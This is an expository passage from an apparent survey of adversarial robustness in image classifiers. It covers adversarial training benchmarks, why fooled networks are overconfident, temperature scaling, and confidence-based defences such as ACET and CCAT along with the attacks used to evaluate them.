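Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass the robustness of PGD training with much less compute. NuAT is 5.8 points ahead of plain PGD-AT but 0.4 points behind PGD-AT with weight averaging. The second comparison is fairer because the single-step networks also use weight averaging. Averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training and took about one extra minute, so it could account for all of NuAT's lead over plain PGD-AT.

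No single-step method in the benchmark beat averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10, but LIET came within half a point of its robustness in 37% of the time, and NuAT did so in 42%.

In plain FGSM training (FGSM-AT), the current weights still collapse partway through. The method reaches 37.28% because weight averaging and choosing the best checkpoint preserve some of the earlier robustness.

AutoAttack also exposes weaknesses that PGD misses. Kim and colleagues' method, which looks for the first point along the FGSM path that fools the network, scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. LIET's score dropped by about six points. Another method, ELLE, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. This spread suggests that at least one of its three networks had masked gradients.

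The other two datasets are harder:

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | 39.50% | 16.62% | 39.99% | 14.87% |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% |
| PGD-AT | 59.11% | 21.44% | 51.37% | 17.04% |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

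LIET again comes close to averaged PGD training in robustness. Its 0.11-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is effectively a tie, given only three runs of each method and standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.16. LIET took a third of the time of PGD training on CIFAR-100 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet, but its clean accuracy was 7.2 and 3.3 points lower. Someone whose classifier is seldom attacked might prefer the longer PGD training.

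NuAT, which had the highest robust accuracy of the single-step methods on CIFAR-10, did worse than plain FGSM training on the other two datasets. Tuning may explain this. Pan's stronger method contains a similar penalty, and it reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty weight that suited CIFAR-10. With a weaker penalty it reached 27.15%, slightly above averaged PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 20.47%. Validation accuracy never fell far enough to trigger the reset, so the reset didn't affect either result. Each run on CIFAR-10 took a little over an hour, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

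Chao Pan wrote the weight-drift paper, is the first author of the benchmark and led the work on LIET. The weight-drift paper takes all its comparison figures from the benchmark instead of retraining the competing methods. The code is public, so others can check the results, but a replication by a separate group would make the small differences between the top methods more credible.

### How robust the best networks are

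A network of this size trained only on CIFAR-10's own images can currently classify at most about half of the test images correctly under attack. With averaged PGD training, it classifies 82% of clean test images correctly and 50% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best methods reach about 27% under the attack on CIFAR-100 and about 20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, almost 25 points ahead of single-step and multi-step training, which both reach only about 50% under the benchmark's rules. The choice between those two methods therefore explains little of the lead. Pan and Yao point out that the leading networks on RobustBench differ widely in architecture and training, and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images made by generative models. Even 100 million images, used once each, would be about twenty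 times as many as the single-step and multi-step networks process in a full run of 100 passes through 49,000 images. A larger network also needs more computation for each image.

Pan and Yao suspect that part of the lead is an artefact. With so many synthetic images, some may closely resemble the test images, which would make the networks look more robust than they are on new pictures. They cite earlier work for this, also with Pan as first author, but do not estimate the size of the effect for the leading networks.

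## Why networks are confident when they are fooled (2016 to 2020)

Adversarial training, whether with one gradient step or several, still leaves a network wrong on many attacked images. The adversarially trained network of 2014 averaged 81.4% confidence on its mistakes. Mistakes made with low confidence would matter less, because a user could reject them. Researchers have since looked for the cause of the high confidence in the attack, the training loss, the network's architecture and the features of the images.

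### Spending the rest of the budget

A fooled network's confidence depends partly on where the attack stops. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, distinguishes two kinds of perturbation. A minimal perturbation is the smallest one that changes the network's answer, and a constrained perturbation is the one that does the most damage within a fixed size limit. DeepFool searches for minimal perturbations, while FGSM and PGD search for constrained ones.

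A minimal perturbation ends at the decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal logits and so equal probabilities, neither above 50%. DeepFool will therefore make almost any softmax classifier appear to have low confidence in its mistakes, even one that would be 99% confident if the perturbation were slightly larger.

FGSM and PGD don't stop there, because the loss keeps rising after the answer has changed. If they cross the boundary with some of the budget unspent, they use the rest to make the true class even less likely. For a linear classifier with two classes, the confidence in the wrong class is

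$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^*)\sum_i |w_i|\bigr)}$$

where ε* is again the smallest budget that changes the answer. On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, steepest at the boundary and almost flat near 100%. In the earlier 784-pixel example, the wrong class reaches 50% at ε = 0.102 and 99% at 0.219. An attacker with slightly more than twice the minimum budget can take this classifier from undecided to 99% confident in the wrong answer.

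A deep network's curve may be less regular, since its gradient changes along the way. With more than two classes, a successful attack doesn't have to produce high confidence. It could reduce the true class to 1% and leave each of nine wrong classes at 11%. The loss would be 4.6, the same as if one wrong class had 99%.

In practice, one wrong class usually pulls far ahead. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, attacked ordinary networks with 80 steps of PGD. They used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets, which is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The last column gives the chance that a random clean image gets higher confidence than a random attacked one:

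| Data | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, attacked | Clean image more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.9% | 35.8% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 99.9% | 1.0% |

On all four datasets, a rejection threshold would tend to discard clean images before attacked ones. We would expect this if the attack had a lot of budget left after crossing the boundary. But Hein and colleagues used only one budget per dataset, so their results don't show how confidence grows with ε.

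The same argument may explain part of the drop in confidence that adversarial training produced in 2014. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks seem to have boundaries further from most images.

The attack can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2014, FGSM was run with the same budget on the same digits against two undefended classifiers. One had an average confidence of 79.3% in its mistakes and the other 97.6%, a difference that must come from the networks.

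### Large logits and the training loss

Classifiers usually train on one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. For such a label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. For the true class this is zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. At 99% confidence the gradient is −0.01, which is small but still pushes the logit up. The reward for larger logits, which the doubled cat, chicken and dog logits illustrated earlier, therefore never quite runs out.

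If this happens in practice, networks that fit their training data very well should be overconfident on new images. Guo and colleagues found that many are. They compared LeNet, an old 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

They then varied one property of a network at a time. Calibration error grew substantially as they made ResNets deeper or wider. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Stronger weight decay improved calibration, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone therefore tends to produce an overconfident network.

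Guo and colleagues also tracked the test loss of a 110-layer ResNet during training. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 250, the network began to overfit and its test loss rose, but its test error fell from 29% to 27%. It was getting more answers right while its probabilities became less reliable. They said they could not claim that capacity and weak regularization cause miscalibration, only that both are closely related to it.

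These results are for ordinary images, but larger logits also affect confidence under attack. Doubling all the weights of the 784-pixel classifier doesn't move its boundary but makes the S-shaped curve twice as steep, so the wrong class reaches 99% at ε = 0.161 instead of 0.219.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily prevent this. It includes attacked images with their correct labels, so a confident mistake on one of them produces a large loss. But a big network can learn to classify the attacked training images correctly too, and then the loss again falls as confidence rises. The large PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gave the true label a probability of about 98% on those images, but it classified less than half of the attacked test images correctly. This suggests that it would be overconfident on attacked test images, for much the same reason that an ordinary network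 is overconfident on clean ones.

The training loss alone doesn't explain why networks are more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Larger logits raise confidence on both.

### Why rescaling cannot correct a wrong answer

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction, temperature scaling, works surprisingly well on most datasets. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

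$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. The cat, chicken and dog logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 gave "chicken" 69%. With $T$ = 2 that falls to 52%, and as $T$ grows all three classes approach 33%.

The network's weights stay fixed and only $T$ is chosen, usually to minimize cross-entropy on labelled images the network hasn't trained on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem with a single best answer, provided that the network misclassifies at least one of those images. At the best $T$, the average loss equals the loss expected under the rescaled probabilities. If the network classifies every image correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the method makes the network more confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping $T$ at 1 or above.

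Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class never changes. If an attack has made "gibbon" the largest logit, it stays the largest at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. More flexible versions multiply the logits by a full matrix, which can change the prediction but can also make it worse.

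Rescaling doesn't help much to separate right answers from wrong ones either. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. Suppose a clean image has a gap of 5 in favour of the right class and an attacked image has a gap of 8 in favour of the wrong one. Their confidences are 99.3% and 99.97%. With $T$ = 4 they fall to 78% and 88%, so the attacked image still has the higher confidence. A user who set a new threshold to accept the same share of clean images would accept the same attacked images as before. With more than two classes, rescaling can change the ranking because the other logits also matter, but nothing in the method makes wrong answers rank lower.

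Guo and colleagues also fit the temperature on clean images. They assume that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution, and an attack breaks that assumption.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, since one in twenty of its predictions at 95% confidence should be wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) first applied temperature scaling to all its classifiers, so that any confident errors beyond the expected rate would be systematic mistakes and not just a sign of poor calibration.

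### Does overconfidence make networks vulnerable?

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) reversed the usual claim in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, arguing that an overconfident network is more likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their view, networks have become too large for their datasets and have too little regularization, so they give confident answers even for inputs far from any training image.

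They tested this by starting from random noise and taking 100 gradient steps towards a chosen class. They reasoned that a good classifier should either remain unsure or become confident only once the noise looked like the class. The published networks of Mądry and colleagues, both undefended and PGD-trained, assigned 100% confidence to images that mostly looked like noise.

A small MNIST network with strong weight decay did better. The same procedure produced images that looked like digits, and the network's confidence in them was 35% to 52%. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues combined weight decay with PGD training, and the network's confidence in the generated images was 29% to 54%. Its accuracy was 56% on clean images and about 40% under a 50-step attack at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

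This is weak evidence that low confidence protects a network. The CIFAR-10 network had also trained on PGD examples, which could explain its robustness. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are a counterexample, since they were far more robust than undefended networks but still 100% confident on noise. On ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues tried to regularize a network by storing its weights and internal values with fewer bits. Under FGSM at 2/255, every version, including the full-precision one, had an error rate between 96.8% and 97.9%.

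Temperature scaling shows that confidence can't directly cause a network to be fooled. Dividing a network's logits by 10 makes it much less confident, but its decision boundary stays in the same place, so every adversarial example still fools it. Temperature scaling can only interfere with the attacker's calculations. Galloway and colleagues themselves compare it with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also changed the softmax temperature and which other researchers broke.

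Too little regularization may still cause both overconfidence and vulnerability. Guo and colleagues found that weak weight decay is associated with overconfidence, and Tanay and Griffin found that it tilts the boundaries of linear classifiers towards the data. If the two problems do share this cause, overconfidence would be a warning sign of vulnerability, but correcting it after training wouldn't make the network more robust.

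### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that the architecture of ReLU networks, a common type of network, makes them highly confident on some inputs, but those inputs may be arbitrarily far from the training data.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. In each region $l$ its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. The theorem assumes that no $V^l$ has two identical rows, which means that no two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Then, for almost every input $x$ and any $\eta > 0$, there is a scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

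$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \eta$$

As α grows without limit, the confidence approaches 1. The proof follows the ray of inputs $\alpha x$ away from the origin:

1. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only a limited number of times and then stays in one for good.
2. In that last region, the logits are $\alpha V x + a$. The logit whose row of $V$ has the largest product with $x$ grows fastest, and its lead over each of the others increases in proportion to α. Only for rare directions do two logits tie for fastest.
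3. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits. When one class is ahead of all the others by an ever larger gap, its probability approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap in the last region is 0.5α − 3. At α = 10 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. At α = 20 the gap is 7 and the confidence is 99.9%. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence, because the gap still grows without limit after division by $T$.

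Hein and colleagues tested how much they had to scale up images of random noise before ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. Most of these inputs are no longer valid images, because their pixel values go above 1. But when the researchers clipped the values to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

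They also proved the opposite result for RBF networks that use softmax. In such a network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each of the $N$ training images:

$$z_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ki}\,\exp\bigl(-\gamma\, d_i^2\bigr)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the input to training image $i$, and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Let $r$ be the smallest of these distances, $K$ the number of classes, and $A$ the largest value of $\sum_i |a_{ji}-a_{ki}|$ for any two classes $j$ and $k$. If

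$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\eta)}$$

then every class has a probability within η of $1/K$. The reason is that all the bumps fade with distance, so all the logits approach zero and the classes tie. With ten classes, γ = 1, $A$ = 100 and η = 0.01, every class has between 9% and 11% once the input is more than 2.64 from all the training images.

The high confidence of ReLU networks far from the training data is therefore not an unavoidable result of softmax, and it doesn't occur in every modern network. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the gap bounded, while batch normalization bounds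 the logits only on the training images. Confidence can still be high when the gap is bounded, since with two classes a gap of 10 is enough for 99.995%.

None of this explains why a network labels a barely altered photograph of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The ReLU theorem concerns inputs that can be moved as far as necessary, whereas an adversarial example has to stay within a small distance of a real image. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. The RBF theorem guarantees low confidence only far from the training images, and adversarial examples may be too close for it to apply.

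Another of their experiments suggests that high confidence far from the training data and high confidence under attack are related but partly separate problems. When they trained networks to be unsure about noise, average confidence on noise fell to the minimum possible, but on adversarial examples it stayed at 98.7% or higher. A stronger version of that training, which also attacked the noise images, did lower confidence on adversarial examples.

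### Real evidence for the wrong class

Another possibility is that the perturbation adds patterns that really do indicate the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

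$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training does not discourage networks from using such features, because they improve accuracy.

Suppose a classifier uses two independent features that follow a bell curve within each class. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative, and the best possible classifier uses the score $2x_1 + 20x_2$. A typical positive example at (1, 0.1) has a score of 4, so the classifier correctly labels it positive with 98% confidence.

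An attacker who can change each feature by 0.3 can move this example to (0.7, −0.2). The first feature still points to the positive class, but the second is now beyond the average of the negative class. The score is 1.4 − 4 = −2.6, so the classifier is 93% confident in the wrong answer. Miscalibration can't be the cause here, because the classifier uses the exact probabilities for its data and is therefore perfectly calibrated on ordinary examples. A classifier that used only the first feature would still be right after the attack, with 80% confidence, but its accuracy on ordinary examples would be 84% instead of 92%.

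To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a different target class, such as cat.
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat.
3. They added the altered image to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog.
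4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, all dogs became cats. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
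| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content of the training images would lead a network to the wrong label. A network that had learned from the shapes of dogs would label every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The useful information must therefore have come from the perturbations, and it carried over to unaltered photographs.

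In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the way networks train.

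Their explanation also accounts for transferred attacks, since different networks are likely to learn the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on images altered using one network and the fixed rule. The architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples transferred from that network.

Two replies from 2019 limit the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so not every adversarial example depends on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say adversarial examples may have other causes too. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features leak into the images with random targets and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, because robust features would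 lower the accuracy there.

In the account Gorton and Lewis proposed in 2025, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and a perturbation can work through interference between features. The network could then be confident in "cat" even if the perturbation contained nothing that occurs in pictures of cats. This account fits Nakkiran's examples more easily than it fits the mislabelled-image experiment, in which the perturbations taught new networks to recognize real photographs.

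The mislabelled-image experiment measured accuracy, not confidence, so the link to confident mistakes is an inference. The CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues averaged 99.9% confidence under attack and 75.1% on clean images. These figures should be closer if a perturbation added only the usual amount of evidence for the wrong class, because a fooled network would then be about as confident as it is on real images of that class. Attacks that allow large perturbations probably push non-robust features well past their values in real images, as with the second feature in the example above.

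## Training networks to lose confidence under attack (2017 to 2022)

Temperature scaling lowers confidence on both clean and attacked images, so it does little to help a user spot a fooled network. Researchers had to change how networks were trained to lower confidence specifically on attacked images. Most of their methods rely on a rejection threshold, a confidence level below which the classifier declines to answer.

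### FGSM examples in deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several copies of a network from different random starts and averaged their probabilities (*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, 2016). If three of five copies are 99% confident that a digit is a 3 and the other two are 99% confident that it is an 8, the average for "3" is only about 60%.

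They also trained each copy on FGSM examples, giving equal weight to the clean and adversarial losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. But their ε was only 1% of the input range, or 2.55 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They wanted the probabilities to change smoothly around each training image. An image with $D$ pixel values has $2^D$ combinations of upward and downward moves, far too many to train on, so they used FGSM to pick one that was likely to raise the loss.

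On MNIST, training on FGSM examples improved accuracy and the quality of the probabilities at every ensemble size, and it helped more than training on random perturbations. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on ten regression datasets, where the network predicts a number and a margin of error. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested only the ensemble, without FGSM examples, because of the computation required. They marked the FGSM step as optional in their algorithm, and most of the improvement came from averaging several networks.

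None of these experiments measured confidence under attack. Ensembles trained on digits did become less certain when shown pictures of letters, but averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so an attack can push them all towards the same wrong answer. Averaging twelve maxout networks had already failed as a defence in 2014.

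### Low confidence around noise images

Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about images that belong to no class. Half of each batch consisted of real images and the other half of noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurred it and restored its contrast. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) minimizes

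$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on real images. In the second, $z$ is a noise image and $u$ is the nearby image on which the network is most confident. With ten classes, the logarithm is 0 if the network is 100% confident and −2.30 if it gives every class 10%. ACET searches for $u$ with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.3, so it needs about as much computation as multi-step adversarial training.

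Leaving out the search gives a simpler method that trains on the noise images as they are. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained in both ways. "Attacked noise" is noise that PGD has altered to raise the network's confidence. The last column shows how many adversarial examples would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images:

| Data | Attacked noise, simple | Attacked noise, ACET | Adversarial examples, simple | Adversarial examples, ACET | Passing the threshold, ACET |
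|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.2% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| SVHN | 94.6% | 10.1% | 99.5% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 86.3% | 97.5% |

With ordinary training, at least 99% of adversarial examples passed the same kind of threshold on every dataset. ACET therefore made a large difference on SVHN and hardly any on CIFAR-100. It had little effect on clean accuracy. The largest change was on CIFAR-10, where test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%.

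Hein and colleagues found the effect on adversarial examples somewhat unexpected, because these images are close to real ones and the network had trained only on noise. ACET lowered confidence on ordinary photographs only when they were quite unlike the training data. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images.

The only attack on real images was one kind of PGD with 80 steps. Such an attack can get stuck when a network is trained to give flat, uncertain outputs, so a more thorough search might have found more confident mistakes. The theorem about ReLU networks far from the data also still applies to networks trained with ACET, which only makes high confidence harder to reach. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up before the network was 99.9% confident rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

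### A label that fades with distance

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained networks to be unsure about perturbed versions of real images. Ordinary adversarial training gives every perturbed image its correct label at 100% probability, up to the edge of the ε-ball, the set of all images within the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why the network's robustness often ends at that edge. The training sets no target for images outside the ball, and high confidence is a poor prediction to extend to them. Confident regions around different classes eventually meet, and an attacker who moves an image from one region into another makes the network misclassify it with high confidence.

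They illustrated this by gradually blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. An adversarially trained network stayed highly confident throughout, even on blends that looked like neither digit. The network trained with their method quickly became uncertain between 2 and 7.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) changes the label on the perturbed images. With $K$ classes, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities:

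$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here onehot($y$) is the usual one-hot label. The exponent ρ sets how fast the label fades, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With ten classes, this gives:

| Share of the budget used | λ | Target for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
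| 5% | 0.60 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% |

The target probability for the true class drops sharply even for very small perturbations. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, changing a single pixel by one step on the 0-to-255 scale uses 13% of the budget and lowers the target to 32%. At the full budget, a confident answer has a high loss even if it is correct. A network that gives the true class 99% has a loss of about 6.1, compared with 2.3 if it gives every class 10%.

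Unlike ordinary label smoothing, CCAT changes the mixture with the size of the perturbation, so the network can stay confident on clean images. One update works as follows:

1. Split a batch into two halves.
2. For each image in one half, run 40 steps of PGD to find the perturbation within the budget that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the largest change to a pixel value and calculate λ and the mixed label.
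4. Add the loss on these perturbed images, with their mixed labels, to the loss on the clean half with its ordinary labels, and update the weights.

Training on the clean half makes the network learn the classes. CCAT requires about 41 gradients for each attacked image and one for each clean image. That averages 21 per image, roughly ten times as many as single-step training. The ordinary adversarial training it competes with also used 40 steps, so CCAT requires almost no more computation than that method.

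### Two points with opposite labels

Stutz and colleagues also used a simple example to show how ordinary adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. The data are two points on a line, 0 and ε, which belong to different classes, and 0 occurs with probability $p_0$. Each point lies within the other's ε-ball, so adversarial training requires both labels at both points. Its best solution is to favour the more common class at both, which gives an error of $\min(p_0, 1-p_0)$.

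CCAT labels a point moved the full distance with the mixture for λ(ε). The equal-probability part of the mixture adds the same amount to both classes, so it doesn't affect which one wins. At 0, the correct class wins if $p_0 > (1-p_0)\lambda(\varepsilon)$, and at ε it wins if $1-p_0 > p_0\lambda(\varepsilon)$. If $p_0$ is 0.7, adversarial training has an error of 30%, while CCAT has no error as long as λ(ε) is below 0.43. With the fading label above, λ(ε) is zero, so both conditions always hold.

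This argument is about clean accuracy, not robustness, because a point that moves all the way actually belongs to the other class. Standard perturbation budgets for images are meant to be too small to allow that. Still, CCAT preserved clean accuracy better than adversarial training in practice. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images, before any rejection, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on batches in which half the images were clean and 8.3% for ordinary training.

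### Setting the threshold

A CCAT network is robust only if it can decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold using 1,000 held-out clean images, so that the network accepted 99% of the ones it classified correctly. On SVHN, the threshold for CCAT was about 0.6. They didn't use attacked images to choose it, so it isn't tuned to any particular attack.

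All the competing networks could reject images by the same rule. On clean CIFAR-10 images, rejection lowered CCAT's error from 10.1% to 6.7% and that of half-clean adversarial training from 16.6% to 15.5%. Judging by these figures, rejection removed about 37% of CCAT's mistakes and about 9% of the other network's, while discarding the same small share of each network's correct answers. So CCAT's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes even without an attack.

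For attacked images, they redefined robust error to allow for rejection:

$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of images with an accepted version that the network gets wrong}}{\text{number of images with an accepted version}}$$

A version of an image is either the unaltered original or any altered copy within the attacker's budget, and τ is the threshold. If nine of ten images have at least one accepted version, and the attacker can find an accepted version that the network misclassifies for three of those nine, the robust error is 33%. At a threshold of zero, the formula gives the usual robust error.

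### Attacks that maximize confidence

The usual attack is a poor test of such a defence because it aims to lower the true class's probability, regardless of which wrong classes gain. Suppose it can reach two perturbed images. On the first, the network gives the true class 1% and each of nine wrong classes 11%. On the second, it gives the true class 8% and one wrong class 92%. The attack selects the first because its loss is higher, 4.6 against 2.5. A confidence threshold of 0.6 rejects that image, so the defence appears to work, although the second image would have passed. DeepFool is an even worse test because it stops at the decision boundary.

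Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) proposed a better test in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*. For each image, the tester runs one attack for each wrong class, maximizing the probability of that class, and keeps the most confident result. The documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library for testing defences, lists the method as MaxConfidence. This method gives the highest possible failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying search is perfect.

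The condition on the threshold matters because a class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class. If the threshold is below 50%, the attack can choose an image that the network classifies correctly and miss one that it gets wrong. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and the highest probability a particular wrong class can reach is 42%, at an image where the true class has 45%. The network still classifies that image correctly. At another image, the wrong class has only 35%, but the true class has 30% and no other class has more than 35%, so the network accepts a mistake. The attack misses this mistake because it keeps the image where the wrong class has the higher probability.

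One set of attacks is enough to calculate the failure rate at all confidence thresholds above 0.5. A tester can then see whether a defence works only at a threshold so high that it also rejects many clean images.

Stutz and colleagues used a similar objective, but each attack targeted whichever wrong class currently had the highest probability. They also had to make PGD search more carefully. If a step didn't raise confidence in a wrong class, the program undid it and reduced the step size. They added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and started some runs from the unaltered image and others from random points. CCAT makes the outputs almost flat near the edge of the ε-ball, so a random start may give the attack little gradient to follow.

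Even this attack was unreliable on its own. Stutz and colleagues tested SVHN networks with 84 runs of seven kinds of attack, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. CCAT's robust error was 23.6% under the strongest single run, but 39.1% under all the runs combined. For half-clean adversarial training, it rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Attacks that needed 200 steps against adversarial training needed up to 1,000 against CCAT.

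They took this as evidence that CCAT is harder to break. It also makes CCAT's robust error less certain. If 84 runs find many mistakes that the best run missed, further runs could find still more, whereas the figure for adversarial training would probably rise little with more runs.

### Where CCAT wins and where it loses

Stutz and colleagues trained the networks below on perturbations limited by the maximum norm. They then attacked them with that budget, a larger one, and other kinds of perturbation. The table gives robust error after rejection, so lower is better:

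| Data | Attack | Adversarial training, half clean | Adversarial training, no clean | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Maximum norm 0.3 (used in training) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | Maximum norm 0.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | Maximum norm 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | Maximum norm 0.06 | 88.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | Euclidean norm 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 29.0% |
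| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm 0.06 | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm 2 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | At most 10 pixels, by any amount | 74.4% | 72.3% | 23.0% |

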